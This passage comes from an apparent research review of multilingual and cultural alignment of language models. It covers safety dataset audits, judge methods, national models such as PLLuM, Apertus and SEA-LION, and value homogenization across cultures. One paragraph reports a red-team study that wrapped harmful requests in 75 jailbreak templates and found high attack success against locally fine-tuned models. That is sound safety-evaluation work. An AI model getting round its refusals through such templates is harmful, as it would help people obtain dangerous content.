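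The review's papers came from a search of titles and abstracts in a November 2025 copy of the archive, so it leaves out preprints and newer work. It shows common practice among academic researchers but not what companies do internally.

### What an audit finds in single languages

A developer who downloads a safety dataset instead of generating one relies on whatever checks its makers did. Onuoha and colleagues audited 25 language slices from 20 safety datasets, with seven slices in Hausa, ten in Swahili and eight in French. They compared general descriptions of each dataset with its methods section, its tables for the language and, where possible, the published files.

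Some text thought to be native was translated. TukaBench, a set of jailbreak prompts for African languages, was written in English and machine-translated, and native speakers then corrected the translations. Descriptions of the dataset suggest instead that speakers wrote the prompts in those languages. The paper describes 986 Hausa prompts, but only 300 are available. Similarly, experts wrote only the English starting material for UbuntuGuard.

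Only six of the 25 slices report agreement between annotators in the slice's language. Some datasets instead report agreement for the whole collection, or how often a judge model agreed with people. Leaving the figure out can be justified, since a second annotator means another person reading abusive text. But without it, a developer can't tell a reliable set of labels from a poor one.

Developers can also count the same text twice. One Swahili dataset of 101,014 labelled items merges three older collections that AfriHate also draws on, so testing a guard model on both datasets doesn't give two independent results.

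UbuntuGuard includes its Hausa policy texts even though they scored below the developers' own threshold of 70 for translation quality, which the Swahili policy texts met. The Hausa dialogues went through the same steps and scored 93.31, so the translator could handle conversational Hausa but struggled with formal policy documents. Automatic quality scores can be unreliable in Hausa, and the only human check on them was one native speaker reading 20 sampled pairs per language.

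The audit has a similar weakness. One person assessed each slice, although the whole team went over the doubtful cases.

### What the remedies cost and how well they work

Language identification is the check that needs the least compute. A small classifier tests whether an answer is in the right language. *Gained In Translation* (Sutawika, Swamy and colleagues, 2026) used one while training a model to reason in 18 languages. A reply earned the language reward only if at least 70 percent of it was in the target language, which left room for mathematical notation. The reward was pass or fail because a sliding scale taught the model to write short replies that scored 100 percent. Language identification can't detect bad writing, and it is least reliable at telling apart closely related languages such as Assamese and Bengali.

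An English reference answer makes the judge's task easier, because the judge only has to pick which of two Swahili replies is closer in meaning to the English answer, rather than decide whether a Swahili solution is good. Sutawika and colleagues used GPT-4o mini as the judge, showed it each pair in both orders to cancel any preference for the first reply, and rewarded replies by the share of comparisons they won. Training with this judge gave an average accuracy of 61.9 percent, compared with 57.8 percent for training without a judge. The gain came entirely from mathematics, where accuracy on school problems rose from 65.3 to 72.5 percent. Accuracy fell by 0.6 points on reading tests and by 2.4 points on general knowledge tests.

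That comparison adds the judge and the reference at the same time, so it doesn't show how much the reference contributed. Sutawika and colleagues do report, though, that the reference made the judge less likely to prefer A to B, B to C and then C to A. The method suits questions with one right answer, provided a good English answer exists. It is a poor choice for advice or customs, because it favors replies close to the English answer. If the English reply to the question about the elderly mother recommends taking the job, a Vietnamese reply that suggests talking to the family first will lose.

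Using several judges multiplies the cost of judging. Fu and Liu took a majority vote of Llama, Qwen and Aya. The vote was more consistent than the least consistent of the three in eight of ten comparisons, but it beat the most consistent one in only two. A vote is useful when a developer doesn't know which judge is best. Once the developer has tested the judges in the language, the best one alone may do as well.

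A majority vote can also combine one judge's verdicts in different languages. In Fu and Lu's version, the judge translates the item, gives a verdict in each language and takes the majority. They also tried a method that needs more computation, in which the judge rereads its conflicting verdicts and the reasons for them, then judges again, for up to three rounds. The table shows the accuracy of Qwen 2.5 7B in percent.

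| Test | Single verdict | Vote across languages | Repeated review |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cause and effect | 58.64 | 49.00 | 63.36 |
| Pronouns | 66.96 | 50.44 | 72.92 |
| Pronouns, translation version | 48.97 | 50.15 | 50.44 |
| Story endings | 74.49 | 75.28 | 78.84 |
| Reading | 62.53 | 63.70 | 63.92 |
| Expert knowledge | 56.18 | 57.14 | 60.27 |

Voting reduced two of the scores to the level of guessing and raised the other four by about a point. Repeated review raised every score, by between 1.4 and 6 points, and it also helped GPT-4.1 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet by two to three points. It takes about a dozen verdicts per item plus the translations, which is a lot for a million examples. Accuracy peaked at the third round while agreement between languages kept rising, so a developer who tracked only agreement would have continued past that point and made the judge worse.

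Checking by native speakers is the only remedy here that can reveal errors shared by the generator and every available judge. A small sample is affordable, but it has to be large enough to be informative. If a speaker finds no faults in 20 examples, as many as 14 percent of the full set could still be faulty. If a speaker finds 16 faults in 100, the true share is probably between 9 and 25 percent. It is better to sample the data that the judge accepted, because the model trains on that data. A second sample from the rejected data shows how much good text the judge discards.

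One reader per language isn't enough, because speakers can disagree with one another as well as with a dataset's labels. MSafeTemp's experts, for example, disagreed with many of its "harmless" labels.

Once the checks exist, reporting results for each language separately takes almost no extra work. If nine languages have 5 percent faulty data and a tenth has 40 percent, the average of 8.5 percent hides the problem in the tenth. Averaging over tasks can also hide differences. With instructions in the language of the answer, the judges in Mehrabi and colleagues' study scored English and low-resource languages almost equally overall, with a difference of 0.009 points. But the low-resource languages scored 0.47 points higher in mathematics, and English scored 0.21 higher in translation. Onuoha and colleagues could find the problem with UbuntuGuard's Hausa policy texts only because its developers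 had published a separate score for those texts.

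## What do national and regional model projects build for themselves?

Public institutions in Poland, Switzerland and Singapore have each built their own language models. Their developers can call on native speakers, public archives and local lawyers, so they should be well placed to produce the alignment data that is missing elsewhere. Polish annotators ranked thousands of answers by hand, but the Swiss and Singaporean projects use models from Alibaba and NVIDIA for most of that work.

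### Why governments pay for their own models

*PLLuM* (Kocoń, Piasecki and colleagues, 2025) traces the Polish project back to a test of ChatGPT on 25 language tasks, which researchers in Wrocław ran soon after the model's release. They found uneven Polish and little knowledge of Polish culture and history. Poland also depended on paid foreign services that nobody there could audit or adapt. In 2023 the Ministry of Digital Affairs funded a consortium of six research institutions, which released its first models in early 2025.

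The Swiss project, Apertus, has a broader motive. Xu, Turki and colleagues (2026) argue in *Apertus 1.5* that language models are becoming infrastructure, and that public institutions should build them in the open so that countries don't depend on a few providers.

Politicians and companies often call national and regional models "sovereign". Chae, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Socio-Cultural Alignment and Technical Safety of Sovereign LLMs*, found no agreed definition. They define them as models that domestic organisations build from local data as a national alternative to the dominant English-centred ones, usually with public money or in line with a national plan. These organisations include private companies such as Naver in South Korea and Mistral in France. NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told a government summit in 2024 that sovereign AI "codifies your culture". NVIDIA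 sells the chips that most of these models train on, so he has a commercial interest in this view.

A country that holds a model's weights can inspect the model, run it on its own computers and keep using it if a foreign supplier changes its terms. Only testing can show whether the model also contains better knowledge of the country or reflects its values.

### Where the examples come from

The table shows who or what produced the alignment data in three projects.

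| Project | Base model | Example answers for SFT | Answers compared or scored | Judge |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PLLuM (Poland) | Open models from Meta, Mistral and others | 49% written or adapted by people, 44% converted from labelled datasets, 7% written by models | Written by open models, some by annotators | Polish annotators |
| Apertus 1.5 (Switzerland) | Its own, trained from scratch | 3.7 million text conversations, many with answers from other developers' models | Written by 24 models and by Apertus itself | Qwen models from Alibaba |
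| SEA-LION v4.8 (Southeast Asia) | NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 | Equal shares of English and the main regional languages | Written by SEA-LION itself | Nemotron 3 Ultra from NVIDIA |

PLLuM's SFT set has 77,574 examples. People wrote or adapted 38,106 of them, sometimes starting from a draft by an earlier PLLuM model. Another 33,789 come from existing Polish datasets, which the team converted with rules, much as Aya did with templates. The other 5,679 were generated by models. Kocoń and colleagues kept that share small partly to avoid passing on another model's biases.

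For the preference data, 33 annotators wrote most of the prompts, and open models wrote the answers. Ranking four answers from best to worst can yield six preference pairs. If no answer was good enough, the annotator could write a fifth, which raises the maximum to ten. In this way, 8,757 rankings produced 55,067 of the 57,374 pairs (the paper's abstract gives 100,000). There are therefore far fewer separate human judgements than pairs, though still far more than most languages have.

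The team had first machine-translated English preference data and had Llama 3.1 and Command R+ correct it, but human reviewers kept about 5 percent. Training on the project's own Polish pairs gave the best alignment results, while models trained on English or mixed data picked up unnatural phrasing and missed Polish context. These results are less favorable to translated data than those of most studies above. The team was comparing its own data with someone else's, which may have biased the results, but bias alone is unlikely to explain the 5 percent figure.

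In the published evaluation, a judge model scored each reply against a reference answer on seven criteria. Meta's Llama 3.1 8B averaged 0.699, and the PLLuM model built on the same base averaged 0.784. The whole gain comes from one criterion, "proactivity", which rose from 0.111 to 0.722 and rewards a reply for explaining the consequences of harm and suggesting countermeasures. The other six scores together fell slightly. Many of the reference answers came from the project's own SFT data, so the result mainly shows that the model learned how the Polish team thinks a careful reply should read. That is a legitimate aim, and the result is perhaps the clearest example here of local annotators changing how a model replies.

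SEA-LION is at the other extreme. *SEA-LION-v4.8* (2026) describes on-policy distillation, which resembles Qin and colleagues' self-distillation except that the teacher is a different and much larger model, NVIDIA's 550-billion-parameter Nemotron 3 Ultra. The model in training writes the replies, and no reader from the region judges them. AI Singapore, which develops SEA-LION, finally merged the trained model's weights with those of NVIDIA's original chat models.

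The results are still good on SEA-HELM, AI Singapore's benchmark, which uses questions that native speakers wrote or helped to localise. The 120-billion-parameter model rose from 49.30 to 63.44 overall, from 21.83 to 56.35 in Tamil and from 4.98 to 31.35 in Burmese. The 30-billion-parameter model gained much less. Its score on the Burmese cultural questions stayed at zero, and its score on the Tamil ones fell from 10.16 to 3.27.

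One cause is the tokenizer rather than the data. NVIDIA's tokenizer splits Tamil, Khmer and Lao text into about five times as many tokens as SEA-LION's earlier tokenizer did, so each training sequence holds less text in those languages. By contrast, Filipino gained four points in the larger model even though the additional pretraining included no Filipino data.

### The Swiss charter

Apertus comes from ETH Zurich, EPFL and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre. Its developers wrote an 11-article charter of the values they wanted the model to have, covering subjects such as preventing harm, personal autonomy and collective decision-making. They then asked Swiss residents whether chatbots should follow each article.

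*Apertus* (2025), the report on the first version, gives an average agreement of 97.3 percent, excluding people who answered "neutral" or "unsure". With them included, 90.8 percent said yes. The percentages move in steps of about half a point, which suggests roughly 185 respondents. Respondents ranked sound reasoning and verified facts as most important. They ranked collective decision-making, probably the article closest to Swiss political habits, among the lowest.

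The survey shows that these people didn't object to the charter, but not that the charter is distinctively Swiss, since people almost anywhere would probably agree that a chatbot should prevent harm. Respondents also didn't have to choose between articles that conflict in a particular case, which is when values start to matter.

For the first Apertus, the developers then gave Alibaba's Qwen3 32B the full charter and asked it to rate each reply from 1 to 9. They averaged the possible ratings, weighted by the probability that Qwen assigned to each, much as SEA-Guard averaged its labelling model's judgments. To check the ratings, they had the same model make a good reply worse step by step and tested whether its ratings fell too. This test can't reveal where Qwen and a Swiss reader would understand an article of the charter differently.

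Apertus 1.5 replaced the ratings with written criticism. A newer Qwen model reads the charter and a reply, and explains how the reply could follow the charter more closely. Apertus then learns to assign the same probabilities without the criticism in its prompt as it would with it. The training prompts were 8,354 safety questions from an English dataset. Apertus's own criticism brought it closer to the charter than Qwen's did, but lowered its mathematics scores by about 3 percent, so Xu and colleagues used Qwen's.

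The charter step may not add much. The project released its 70-billion-parameter model without it because early runs damaged the model's performance in mathematics, a problem the team later traced to a mismatched tokenizer setting. General preference training, in which Qwen judges scored qualities such as truthfulness and helpfulness, had already raised that model's charter score by 21.3 points. Once the setting was fixed, the charter step added about 2.4 percent. The charter score therefore seems to measure mostly ordinary good behaviour, as judged by Qwen.

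Local knowledge of the language is easier to find. Romansh, a Swiss national language, has six varieties, and the first version of Apertus tended to mix them up. For version 1.5, the developers took 5,000 existing texts in each variety, machine-translated them into German, and trained the model to turn the German back into the original. As in the reverse instructions method, the model learns to write from Romansh texts rather than from a translator's output.

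### Do home-grown models know their own society better?

Chae and colleagues tested this claim across countries using ten models of the 2024 generation. GPT-4o and Llama 3 8B, both American, were the baselines. The others were two Mistral models from France, two Qwen2 models from China, HyperClova X and Exaone 3 from South Korea, Typhoon from Thailand and a Nordic version of Llama 3 from AI Sweden.

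Each model answered 100 to 227 multiple-choice questions per language, in English, French, Chinese, Korean, Thai and Norwegian. The questions came from citizenship tests, school and civil service exams and quizzes, and covered subjects such as history, traditions and popular culture. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for the home-grown models and the two American ones.

| Language | Home-grown model | Its score | GPT-4o | Llama 3 8B |
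| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| French | Mistral 123B | 95.2 | 98.1 | 81.9 |
| Chinese | Qwen2 72B | 85.3 | 81.7 | 45.9 |
| Korean | HyperClova X | 71.7 | 87.6 | 37.9 |
| Korean | Exaone 3 7.8B | 44.8 | 87.6 | 37.9 |
| Thai | Typhoon 8B | 45.8 | 72.7 | 47.1 |
| Norwegian | Nordic Llama 3 8B | 61.4 | 95.1 | 62.4 |

Only Qwen beat GPT-4o on questions in its home language, Chinese. Its small 7-billion-parameter version got the same score as the large one. The Chinese questions came from C-Eval, a public test that features prominently in Alibaba's own evaluations, so familiarity with the test may have helped both versions.

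GPT-4o is a demanding baseline for a model with 8 billion parameters. Llama 3 8B is a more informative one because the Thai and Nordic teams started from it. After extra training on local text, both of their models scored about a point lower than Llama on their local exams. That difference is within the noise, which suggests the extra training added nothing measurable to this kind of knowledge. The Nordic comparison is also imperfect because the model is Swedish and the test was Norwegian. Among the six small models, the locally built one scored highest only in Chinese and Korean.

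Fifteen native speakers, who didn't know which model wrote what, also rated open-ended answers and continuations of passages from famous novels on a scale of 1 to 5. For cultural fit in the open-ended answers, GPT-4o scored 5.0 in Norwegian and the Nordic model 1.8, while in Thai GPT-4o scored 4.0 and Typhoon 3.0. The clearest lead for a local model was in the Korean continuations, where HyperClova X scored 4.7 for cultural fit and GPT-4o 4.3. With two or three raters per language and only fair to moderate agreement between them, a gap of 0.4 is weak evidence of a real difference.

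The open-ended questions came from CultureBank, so they suit foreigners better than locals. In one of the Thai prompts, someone planning a three-week business trip to Thailand asks for advice on etiquette.

The team behind Apertus, Switzerland's national model, built its own test of Swiss knowledge, which includes questions in Romansh. The pretrained 70-billion-parameter Apertus got 60.2 percent right, while Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters got 68.6 and Qwen2.5 with 72 billion got 72.7. The 8-billion-parameter Apertus got 62.1 percent, beating the Llama of its size but not the Qwen. Large foreign models were apparently trained on a great deal of text about Switzerland, and a national project can't easily match the amount of text they were trained on.

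The safety results in the cross-national study are worse. Chae and colleagues took ten harmful requests on subjects such as crime, hate speech and self-harm, and wrapped each one in 75 jailbreak templates, for 750 attacks per model. The attacks succeeded 15.6 percent of the time against Llama 3 8B, and two to three times as often against Typhoon and the Nordic model, which are both built on it. For models from smaller companies with a mainly domestic market, the success rate ranged from 32.2 to 73.6 percent.

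The exact rates come from one automated attack method on models that are now two years old, so they are weak evidence about current models. But the cause is general. Earlier research had found that further training weakens a model's refusals even when the new data is harmless, so a team that adds Thai text to a foreign model has to rebuild the refusals afterwards. Chae and colleagues found no documented safety measures for Typhoon or the Nordic model. PLLuM included safety prompts in its preference data and put a separate filter in front of the model, and MSafeTemp has since tested and retrained Apertus for safety.

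### Who speaks for a country?

Projects that collect local judgements have to decide whose judgements count. PLLuM documents its choice in unusual detail, and it favours official standards over public opinion. About 10,000 examples in its preference data concern controversial or sensitive subjects, and only annotators at NASK, a national research institute, saw those prompts. They had extra training in ethical annotation, and the project's training materials followed national AI ethics guidelines. External annotators, supplied by a contractor after a competitive tender, saw only neutral prompts. All annotators had to match expert labels closely enough on 100 trial items before starting, and the project reviewed the whole process for compliance with the EU's AI Act.

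On the questions that divide Poles most, the labels come from people trained by an official body and screened by the project for agreement with its experts. Someone who disagreed with the experts about what counts as fair might not have passed the trial. The labels may well match what most Poles think, but the procedure doesn't check this.

This design spares contractors from reading abusive text and makes the labels consistent. It also suits the ministry's aim of building an assistant for public offices, where the law is usually the right authority. If a shopkeeper asks whether she may open on Sunday, the assistant should describe Poland's restrictions on Sunday trading, whatever voters think of them. But if she asks whether the restrictions are a good idea, the answer isn't in the law. The project's evaluation instructions then favour caution, since a reply is rated less safe if it touches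 on political ideologies or subjects likely to cause conflict.

Companies are harder to assess. Developers haven't disclosed the training data for most of the models that Chae and colleagues tested, so outsiders can't tell whose preferences a "Korean" or "French" model learned.

Developers who consult a sample of the public, which seems like the democratic alternative, need a rule for handling disagreements. *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024), an experiment by Anthropic, based a model's principles on statements from members of the public. The researchers left out statements with low overall support, such as that an AI should be an ordained minister. They also left out statements that divided the opinion groups, such as that the AI should put the common good before individual rights, or that it should put individual liberty before collective welfare.

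*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026), a legal analysis, objects that such a process is a kind of majority rule. Requiring consensus between groups softens that objection, since a majority can't impose a principle that one of the groups rejects. But it also means that only principles hardly anyone disputes survive, and on the disputed ones the model falls back on its other training data. The Swiss survey has a milder form of the same weakness, because its respondents could only react to articles that the developers had already written.

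No single source of authority suits every question. Law can settle what a public office should tell a citizen, and trained staff can label requests for weapons. For the question about the elderly mother, a representative sample would be the best of the four, provided the developer keeps the full distribution of answers and not only the most common one.

### What it costs compared with adapting a foreign model

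Most regional projects adapt foreign models. *OpenSeal* (2026) lists three Southeast Asian families (an earlier SEA-LION, Sailor 2 and SeaLLM 3) that all started from open models and continued pretraining on regional text. Jupiter-N in Britain started from an NVIDIA model. The Tiny Aya team instead used its own base model and made regional versions with separate fine-tuning mixes.

SEA-LION's published figures show how cheap the computing can be. The additional pretraining of its larger model took 32 GPUs about 187 hours, and post-training took about 112 GPUs for a day. Together that is roughly 8,700 GPU-hours, or about $26,000 at an assumed $3 an hour. This leaves out salaries, data preparation and failed runs, which probably cost far more. By comparison, the first Apertus was trained from scratch on 15 trillion tokens, about 450 times as many as were used in the additional pretraining of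 SEA-LION's larger model.

After cleaning, Poland's PLLuM team had about 140 billion tokens of Polish text, while leading models train on trillions. So although it experimented with training from scratch, it built its released chat models on Llama and Mistral bases. Only about 30 billion of those tokens carry open licences, so the project publishes some models that businesses may use and others, trained on the full corpus, for non-commercial use only.

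If the goal is better Burmese or Tamil, a small budget is better spent on adapting a foreign model than on training one from scratch. Because Apertus was trained from scratch, its developers can document every source, honour website owners' requests to be excluded, and choose a tokenizer that suits their languages. SEA-LION's developers could not choose their own tokenizer without altering parts of the model they inherited. A ministry that needs guarantees about sources and exclusions can't get them by fine-tuning Llama.

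Neither route supplies local preferences, which are also the part a small country can most easily afford. PLLuM's 8,757 rankings required trained readers rather than a supercomputer. The project keeps those rankings and can reuse them with its next base model, whereas a model trained on a foreign judge's scores has to be retrained before it can reflect anyone else's preferences.

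## Does one model's data make values converge across cultures?

The worry that AI will make cultures more alike combines three claims: that a model expresses the same values in every language, that different models express the same values because they learn from the same teacher models, and that people who use these models come to write or think alike. Researchers call the loss of differences in expressed values "value homogenization". Evidence for one claim is at most weak evidence for the others.

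An invented example shows why. In country A, 70 percent of people prefer a family-first answer to the question about the elderly mother, compared with 30 percent in country B. A model gives a family-first answer 5 percent of the time in both countries' languages. The table compares this model with two other invented models.

| Share of family-first answers (%, invented) | Country A | Country B | Difference |
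| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| People | 70 | 30 | 40 |
| The model described above | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| A model that reproduces the average of both countries | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| A model that always gives the local majority's answer | 100 | 0 | 100 |

The countries differ by 40 points, but the first model's two versions don't differ at all. The averaging model's versions don't differ either, but it is 20 points from each population, while the first model is 65 points from country A and 25 from country B. The averaging model also gives both kinds of answer equally often. The majority model exaggerates the difference between countries and drops every minority view. Researchers therefore need to measure the difference between countries, the variety within each one, and the distance from what people there prefer.

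None of this shows how the model affects people's values. If half the population of each country adopted the model's mix of answers, the family-first shares would fall to 37.5 and 17.5 percent, and the difference between the countries would halve to 20 points. If everyone ignored the model, the difference would stay at 40 points.

### One model in several languages

*Understanding Cultural Alignment in Multilingual LLMs via Natural Debate Statements* (2026) comes closest to testing the zero in the table. The study scored models on Hofstede's cultural dimensions, such as how readily a society accepts unequal power, using English and Chinese prompts. GPT and DeepSeek each differed significantly between the languages on two dimensions. Most other comparisons showed no significant difference, which may be a sign of one common profile, according to the study. But a small test can also miss a real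 difference, so the evidence is suggestive at most.

A model that gives different answers in different languages doesn't necessarily respect cultural differences. *Towards Cross-lingual Values Judgment* (2026) found a 26-point gap between GPT-5.2's best and worst languages in how accurately it judged values in text. A model may therefore answer a dilemma differently in one language because it misread it. Farid and colleagues found that models' moral verdicts changed with the language but had only sparse and inconsistent links to the values that speakers of each language reported.

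Style adapts more clearly than values do. In *AI-Generated Email Drafts Shift Culturally Distinctive Communication Styles in Professional Email*, Sakai, Shoda and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash write 54 drafts of workplace emails from English and Japanese prompts. They counted markers of indirect, deferential writing, such as hedges and apologies, and found 10.5 per 100 words in drafts from Japanese prompts, compared with 7.8 in drafts from English prompts. A model can adopt a more Japanese style, however, and still give advice that reflects American values.

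### Fifteen thousand people and 21 models

*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* has the best evidence that different models share values. Its researchers, mostly at Meta, surveyed 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 of 60 everyday prompts, with four answers to each. The researchers chose three of the answers to span a dimension of values, with one at each end and a balanced one between them. The fourth was Llama 3.3's default answer.

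Most prompts concerned two dimensions that political scientists derived from the World Values Survey. One runs from traditional and religious values to secular ones, and the other from economic and physical security ("survival") to self-expression. Each choice scored 0, 0.5 or 1, and a person's position was their average score. The 21 models answered the same prompts freely, and a GPT-4o judge compared each answer with the balanced one.

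In every country, people's positions centred on the balanced answers but spread widely in all directions. In English, all 21 models scored almost entirely in the secular, self-expressive corner. Only 41 percent of people's positions were at or above the models' lowest scores on both dimensions, including those of people more secular than any model.

The lean was weaker in French, Italian and Portuguese, and some models shifted towards traditional and survival values in Hindi. So although the study supports convergence between models, it is also evidence that each model's values are not identical in every language.

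The contrast between people and models is probably smaller than it looks. Each person answered only about seven prompts per dimension, so even people choosing at random would have ended up scattered around the centre, whereas each model's score averaged about three times as many prompts. The scoring also gave an answer slightly more secular than the balanced one the same score of 1 as a strongly secular answer, which pushes models towards the corner. Neither problem explains why 21 models from different developers all lean the same way.

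The survey doesn't test whether shared teachers caused this. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) reports that different models often converge on very similar answers, and warns that this undermines the supposed benefit of distilling several models into one. This is a problem for projects such as Tiny Aya, which fuses answers from three teachers. If all three advise taking the job in the other city, the fusor has no other advice to use. But models could also give similar answers because they were pretrained on the same web pages, even if none of them learned from another.

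*What if I ask in alia lingua?* (2025) suggests that models remain distinct from one another. On a multilingual exam, a model's answers in two languages agreed with each other more than with other models' answers. Consistency across languages was lower on culturally sensitive subjects than in science and mathematics. However, models that give different exam answers can still give the same advice on personal matters, such as how to treat a parent.

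### Offering people a real choice

Collecting new preferences in each country doesn't help if every candidate answer reflects the same values. In the invented example, the model gives a family-first answer 5 percent of the time, so the chance that a set of four answers contains at least one is $1 - 0.95^4$, or about 19 percent. In the other 81 percent of sets, annotators in both countries choose between four versions of the same advice, so the resulting datasets would look alike even though the annotators disagree.

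The Meta researchers found this problem in real models. On average, a set of four independently sampled answers included one reflecting traditional values only 15 percent of the time and one reflecting survival values 30 percent of the time. Choosing words more randomly didn't reliably help.

Their remedy is negatively correlated sampling, in which having one kind of answer in a set makes another of the same kind less likely. They implemented it by prompting one model to write four answers at once that "represent diverse values". The average share of sets with a traditional answer rose to 60 percent, and the share with a survival answer rose to 53 percent. So the models could write such answers but rarely did so by default.

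To test whether the new prompt improves training, the researchers took prompts from the PRISM preference dataset and compared three sources of candidate answers: one Llama model sampled repeatedly, PRISM's original 21 models, and one Llama model with the new prompt. A judge model picked the answer that best matched a given value, such as traditional values, and the researchers fine-tuned two Llama models on these choices. With candidates from either of the first two sources, the fine-tuned models beat their original versions on that value only about half the time, no better than chance. With the new prompt, they won about 70 to 90 percent of comparisons.

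One model prompted for variety therefore produced more useful data than 21 models sampled independently. However, the same judge labelled the training data and scored the results. The experiment shows that a model can learn what the judge labels as traditional values, but Brazilians or Indians who hold traditional values might not recognise them in those labels. The variety also depends on which values the generating model produces.

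The researchers then used the method to build Community Alignment, an open dataset of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 annotators in the same five countries. About two thirds of the comparisons are not in English, compared with 1 percent in PRISM. Annotators explained their choice in 44 percent of all comparisons. At least ten people judged each of 2,582 prompts, so a developer can estimate how opinion divides instead of recording only the most popular answer. Ten votes give only a rough estimate. If 70 percent of a country prefers an answer, the share in a random group of ten will typically be off by about 14 points.

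### Do people who write with AI become more alike?

In *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances* (Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha, 2024), 60 Indians and 58 Americans wrote four short texts in English: one each about their favourite food, public figure and festival, and an email asking a boss for two weeks' leave. Of these participants, 36 Indians and 29 Americans, chosen at random, saw suggestions from GPT-4o as they typed, and the rest wrote unaided. GPT-4o's first food suggestion was always pizza or sushi, and its first festival suggestion was always Christmas.

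The average cosine similarity between an Indian and an American text on the same subject was 0.48 without AI and 0.54 with it. Texts also became more alike within each country. To find the direction of the change, Agarwal and colleagues compared each group's AI-assisted texts with the other group's unaided texts. With AI, Indians' writing moved 0.22 standard deviations towards Americans' unaided writing, and Americans' writing moved 0.12 towards Indians'.

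A classifier predicted the writer's country correctly 90.6 percent of the time when people wrote without AI and 83.5 percent when they wrote with it. On the emails alone, its accuracy fell from 82.9 to 60 percent, when always guessing "Indian" would have scored 55 percent. Agarwal and colleagues designed the email task to bring out implicit differences rather than references to things such as dishes or festivals, so they interpreted the drop as a loss of style. Grammar correction doesn't seem to explain the drop, since errors fell by similar amounts for writers from both countries.

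The content of the texts changed less clearly. Three of 24 Indians chose Christmas as their favourite festival without AI, and five of 36 did with it. No Indian chose sushi without AI, and three did with it. But accounts of the same festival could become more generic with AI. One essay about Diwali written without AI describes worshipping the goddess Lakshmi and honouring cows, while one written with AI describes "a time for family gatherings and joyous celebrations".

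These effects are modest, and the statistical tests make them look more certain than they are. The main test counts 6,960 pairs of texts as separate observations, although they come from only 118 people.

Sakai and colleagues (2026) ran a newer and better-controlled test, though not a direct replication. They registered their hypotheses in advance and had 86 Japanese and 89 American employees write to a supervisor in their own languages. Each person wrote one email unaided and two with a complete draft they could edit. One draft was direct, and the other was indirect and deferential.

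| Change in markers per 100 words | Direct draft | Deferential draft |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Japanese writers | −3.70 | +0.23 |
| American writers | −0.53 | +4.90 |

The two groups' emails became more similar in style whichever draft they both used. The direction of the change depended on the draft, so the effect isn't limited to Western models and non-Western users. A deferential default would change American emails more than Japanese ones.

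The result follows partly from people's heavy use of the drafts, which supplied between 87 and 95 percent of the words in the final emails. A draft that resembled a person's usual style could therefore hardly change it. Sakai and colleagues had also picked the drafts that contrasted most, and real drafts would usually differ less. They analysed only people who generated a draft both times, which was 97 percent of the Japanese participants but 64 percent of the Americans. This leaves out Americans who would rather write their own emails, so the effect on Americans in general is probably smaller.

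Both experiments show that writing converges while people use the tool. Neither tested whether people wrote differently afterwards without it, and a person's writing can change without their values changing. Sakai and colleagues cite a 2026 experiment by Williams-Ceci and others in which biased writing assistants shifted users' attitudes on social issues. This is some evidence of an effect on opinions, but it doesn't show that the values of two countries are converging.

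### When should answers be the same in every language?

Some researchers want models to be more consistent across languages. *Mitigating Cross-Lingual Cultural Inconsistencies in LLMs via Consensus-Driven Preference Optimisation* (Resck, Augenstein and Korhonen, 2026) starts from the case of a British user who asks a question about literature. The model answers Shakespeare when asked in English and Cervantes when asked in Spanish, although it has information that the user is British. A consistent answer would be more accurate here, because the change of language has overridden the user's identity.

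C-3PO prompts the model with the same multiple-choice questions about everyday life in eight languages and takes the most common answer as the consensus, provided it appears in at least two languages and there is no tie. In each language, the consensus becomes the better answer in a preference pair. If the model answered differently in that language, its answer becomes the worse one. DPO then trains the model on these pairs.

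After training, agreement across the eight languages rose by 0.07 to 0.10 in three open models, measured by a version of Fleiss' kappa that counts every invalid reply as a disagreement. For Gemma 2, it rose from 0.581 to 0.658. The mix of countries that the answers matched hardly changed. But the share of Llama 3.1 8B's answers that fitted the stated nationality fell from 49.9 to 43.1 percent, and its score on local knowledge fell from 69.8 to 62.0 percent. A version with a softer consensus recovered most of these losses.

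Resck and colleagues point out that consistency and fidelity to the user are separate qualities. A model that gives a Mexican user the typical American answer in every language is consistent but unfaithful to that user.

Their method is in tension with their advice. They recommend consistency training only where the user's culture is explicit, and accept that adapting to the language is often appropriate otherwise, yet their training questions name no nationality. Suppose a question asks what people usually eat for breakfast, and the model answers bread in five languages and rice in Korean. The training pair would mark bread as better than rice in Korean, though rice may well have been the more useful answer. Stating nationalities in the training questions, and taking the consensus separately for each, would fit their advice better.

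Giving the same answer in every language is accurate when the language of the question gives no reason to change the answer. A model should give the same safe dose of a medicine for a given patient in Turkish and in French, and in both languages it should refuse to help a man hit his wife. Answers should also match across languages when users have given the same details about who they are or which country they mean. Without those details, an identical answer can hide real differences, such as which number to call for an ambulance or what adult children owe their parents. Language is only a clue to the user's country or culture. A question in Spanish could come from Madrid, Lima or Los Angeles, so a model may do better to ask or to give more than one answer.

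Medical professionals disagree about when answers should be the same across languages and when they should be adapted. *Perspectives on Cross-Lingual Consistency in LLMs for Medical Questions* (2026) found that 53.7 percent of medical professionals favoured consistency over adaptation. In the United States 57 percent favoured adaptation, compared with 47 percent in Spain and 35 percent in Germany. Models answering as medical professionals favoured consistency 83.6 percent of the time and didn't reproduce the differences between countries.

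Making answers consistent across languages also means choosing which answer becomes the common one. C-3PO uses the model's own most frequent answer, but Resck and colleagues warn that the same method could impose one culture's answers everywhere. *Same Values, Different Languages?* (2026) steers models towards a chosen target, Chinese social values, in several languages. The technique would work equally well for American values, and in either case it would erase the values of users elsewhere from the model's answers.

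### One model for several value systems

The opposite approach, known as pluralistic alignment, is to train one model to represent several sets of values. Researchers distinguish three versions. An Overton-pluralistic model presents the range of reasonable answers, a steerable one answers from whichever perspective the user specifies, and a distributional one gives each answer as often as the population would. In the invented example, a distributional model would give family-first advice 70 percent of the time in country A. According to *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties* (2026), few papers have tried to train a model to match a population's distribution of answers.

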